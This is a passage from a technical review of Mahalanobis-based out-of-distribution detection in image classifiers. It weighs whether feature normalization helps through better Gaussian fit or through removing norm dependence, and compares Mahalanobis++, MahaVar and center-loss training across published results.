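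### Fit or feature norm?

A more serious difficulty is that normalization both improves the fit and stops the score from depending on the length of the feature vector. Removing that dependence might improve detection by itself.

The rescaling experiment on SwinV2-B strongly supports this rival explanation. Müller and Hein changed only the OOD norms, which moved detection from one extreme to the other but left the quality of the fit unchanged.

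They would answer that scores depend on the norm because the Gaussian model fits poorly. In their account, the correlation between scores and norms comes from large differences in average norm between classes, and ID norms would hardly vary if the model fit well. This explanation is right for ID inputs but not for OOD inputs. Even when the classes are exactly Gaussian, as in the earlier example, the distance formula tends to give short vectors smaller distances.

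The norm also can't fully explain the better detection, since the cosine score ignores length too and detects worse than Mahalanobis++. Results for the augreg ViT don't favor either explanation. Its features fit a Gaussian well and its scores don't depend on the norm, so both explanations predict that normalization won't help it.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Two interventions on an existing network could separate them without any retraining.

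One experiment could change the tails without changing the dependence on the norm. It would keep the fitted means and covariance but replace the ID test features with random draws from the fitted Gaussians. The OOD scores would stay the same, but the ID distances would change, moving the threshold to about 1,100 for 1,024-dimensional features. The FPR95 would then be the share of OOD images whose squared distance is below 1,100. If the FPR95 of SwinV2-B on NINCO fell from 58.2% to near the 31.3% that normalization achieves, the effect of heavy tails and loose classes on the threshold would be enough to explain the poor detection. If it hardly changed, the poor detection would have another cause.

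The reverse test leaves the ID features unchanged and rescales each OOD image's feature vector, keeping its direction, to match the norm of a randomly chosen ID image's features from the same predicted class. The fit and the threshold stay the same, but unusually short features can no longer make an OOD image pass as ID. A large improvement in detection would suggest that the norm is responsible.

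Both effects could be real, and they could overlap. If applying both interventions still left a gap to Mahalanobis++, the likely source would be the means and covariance, because Mahalanobis++ re-estimates them after normalization and the interventions do not change them.

### Does the gain hold up elsewhere?

Other groups have reproduced the benefit of normalization on most networks, whatever its cause. Kim and Yoon tested normalization while developing MahaVar, which adds a variance term to the normalized score. They used five OOD sets for ImageNet and six for each CIFAR dataset. The figures are mean FPR95.

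| Network and ID data | Plain Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | MahaVar |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 83.9% | 45.1% | 41.3% |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 56.3% | 48.3% | 44.5% |
| ViT-B, ImageNet | 48.4% | 48.9% | 48.5% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 66.5% | 49.6% | 45.6% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 90.7% | 70.3% | 68.0% |

Normalization nearly halves the error on this ResNet-50, and on the iNaturalist plant images it lowers the FPR95 from 93.8% to 24.9%. On Müller and Hein's ResNet-50, by contrast, it made detection slightly worse on average and clearly worse on far-OOD images. The architecture is the same, so the earlier exception must come from the training or the set-up.

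The ViT-B's FPR95 does not improve, although its AUROC rises from 87.1% to 87.9%. Measuring its feature norms would be an easy test of the misfit account. The lack of improvement in FPR95 fits the account if the norms vary as little as those of the augreg ViT, but is a counterexample if they vary widely.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) reports a broader comparison of 22 scores. It tests VGG-13, an older convolutional network, trained from scratch, and a fine-tuned ViT, using four small-image datasets, three training methods and five random seeds. The main measure is the share of inputs that a detector wrongly accepts, averaged over all thresholds. Mahalanobis++ beat the plain Mahalanobis distance in 93% of the comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on the ViT.

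Although Mahalanobis++ beat the plain distance, it rarely reached the group of scores that were statistically indistinguishable from the best. It did far better on ImageNet, where it was the single best score in 34% of comparisons, against 6% for the plain distance. Normalization therefore helps fairly generally, but the high ranking that Müller and Hein report seems specific to ImageNet.

The same study found that keeping only the features' main directions of variation, which doesn't equalize their norms, improved the plain distance with VGG-13 in 50 of 64 comparisons. Several quite different changes can evidently help a Mahalanobis detector, so an improvement after normalization is weak evidence about which fault had hurt detection.

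All these experiments use image classifiers. Talur and colleagues used features from a language model in their chatbot experiments, but they varied only the covariance estimate, so their results don't show whether uneven norms cause the same problem in text.

### Better detection with the same fit

MahaVar is informative here because its extra term can improve detection without touching the fit. The plain detector uses only the distance to the nearest class. Kim and Yoon noticed that an ID image is usually close to one class and far from all the others, while an OOD image tends to have less of a contrast. They therefore add the variance of the squared distances Dₖ across classes:

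s(z) = −minₖ Dₖ(z) + α · Varₖ[Dₖ(z)],

where α sets the weight of the new term. Suppose there are four classes, and an ID image has squared distances of 10, 50, 50 and 50. Their variance is 300. An OOD image with distances of 10, 20, 30 and 40 is just as close to its nearest class, so the plain detector can't tell the two apart, but its variance is only 125. With α = 0.05, the scores are 5 and −3.75.

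Kim and Yoon also added the variance term to raw features. The table gives the mean FPR95 over their three ImageNet networks.

| Score | Raw features | Normalized features |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest distance only | 62.9% | 47.4% |
| With the variance term | 52.3% | 44.7% |

Using the variance term with raw features doesn't change the features, means or covariance, so the Gaussian fit is as poor as before. Yet the FPR95 falls by 10.5 points, about two-thirds of the reduction from normalization. Most of the improvement is therefore possible without a closer fit.

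The formula suggests why the two corrections overlap. In the squared distance of a rescaled vector tz, the term t² zᵀΣ⁻¹z is the same for every class, so it drops out of the variance. If all the class means are equally far from the origin in Mahalanobis distance, the term μₖᵀΣ⁻¹μₖ drops out too, leaving

Varₖ[Dₖ(tz)] = 4t² Varₖ[zᵀΣ⁻¹μₖ].

Halving the length of a vector cuts its variance to a quarter, so the short vectors that the plain detector accepts too easily get the smallest bonus. On raw features, the variance term may therefore work partly by offsetting the effect of the norm. That would be consistent with the table, where normalization improves detection by 15.4 points without the variance term and by 7.6 with it.

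With normalized features, the further gain of 2.7 points can't come from the norm. Kim and Yoon explain it through neural collapse. In a fully collapsed network, an ID image would have a distance of zero to its own class and the same large distance to all the others. They prove that the variance of these distances is then higher for ID images than for OOD images, provided that the OOD feature is nearly perpendicular to every class mean. With 1,000 classes and class means of length 1, the feature must be within about 2 degrees of perpendicular to every mean, and even a random direction in 1,024 dimensions would almost certainly fail this for some class.

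A formula from their proof is more useful. Under the same idealized geometry, with centered and normalized features and Euclidean distances, the variance is

4R²ρ / (C − 1),

where C is the number of classes, R is the length of the class means and ρ is the share of the feature's squared length that lies in the space spanned by those means. ID features had the higher average share in all 22 combinations of network and dataset with at least as many features as classes. A perfectly fitted Gaussian score would still miss this signal, because it depends almost entirely on the nearest class. The ViT-B has 768 features, too few for 1,000 equally spaced means, and the variance term raises its AUROC by only 0.3 points, compared with 1.2 on each of the other two networks.

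The comparison slightly favors MahaVar because Kim and Yoon chose α with OOD validation images, while Mahalanobis++ has nothing to tune. The variance alone is a poor score, with an FPR95 of 88.9%.

### Do tighter clusters help?

A class can be compact without being Gaussian, so training a network to produce tighter clusters tests a different explanation from Gaussian fit. In theory, tighter clusters should improve detection. If every class shrank to half its width while the class means and the OOD features stayed fixed, Σ would shrink too. ID distances would therefore stay the same, while the squared distances of OOD inputs from the class means would become four times as large.

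Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, found the reverse. Ray trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without center loss, an extra penalty that pulls each feature vector towards the center of its class. The detector normalized features from two layers and computed a Mahalanobis distance. A small network then combined that distance with a cosine similarity and the classifier's uncertainty.

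| Training | Accuracy | House numbers | CIFAR-100 subset | Noise | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With center loss | 93.4% | 91.6% | 89.6% | 99.8% | 93.7% |
| Without center loss | 93.1% | 93.7% | 90.8% | 100.0% | 94.8% |

Ray suggests that overly tight clusters distort the covariance or make it harder to notice inputs between classes. Alternatively, the loss may also draw OOD features towards the class centers, which would cancel the advantage.

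The evidence that center loss harms detection is weak. The table compares one training run with center loss to one without, and their mean AUROC differs by 1.2 points. Five runs with center loss varied by ±0.85 points, so chance could easily produce a difference that large. The scores also come from a combining network trained on house numbers and noise, not from a plain Mahalanobis detector.

Other evidence points the opposite way. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite an experiment by Harun and colleagues in which stronger neural collapse improved OOD detection. They also measured collapse in eight ways to see whether it could predict which of their 22 scores would suit a network. None of these measures tests for heavy tails or equal class covariances. A predictor trained on the VGG-13 networks produced good shortlists of scores for ResNet-18 networks, but on 47 ImageNet networks its shortlists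 were about as good as random ones of the same size.
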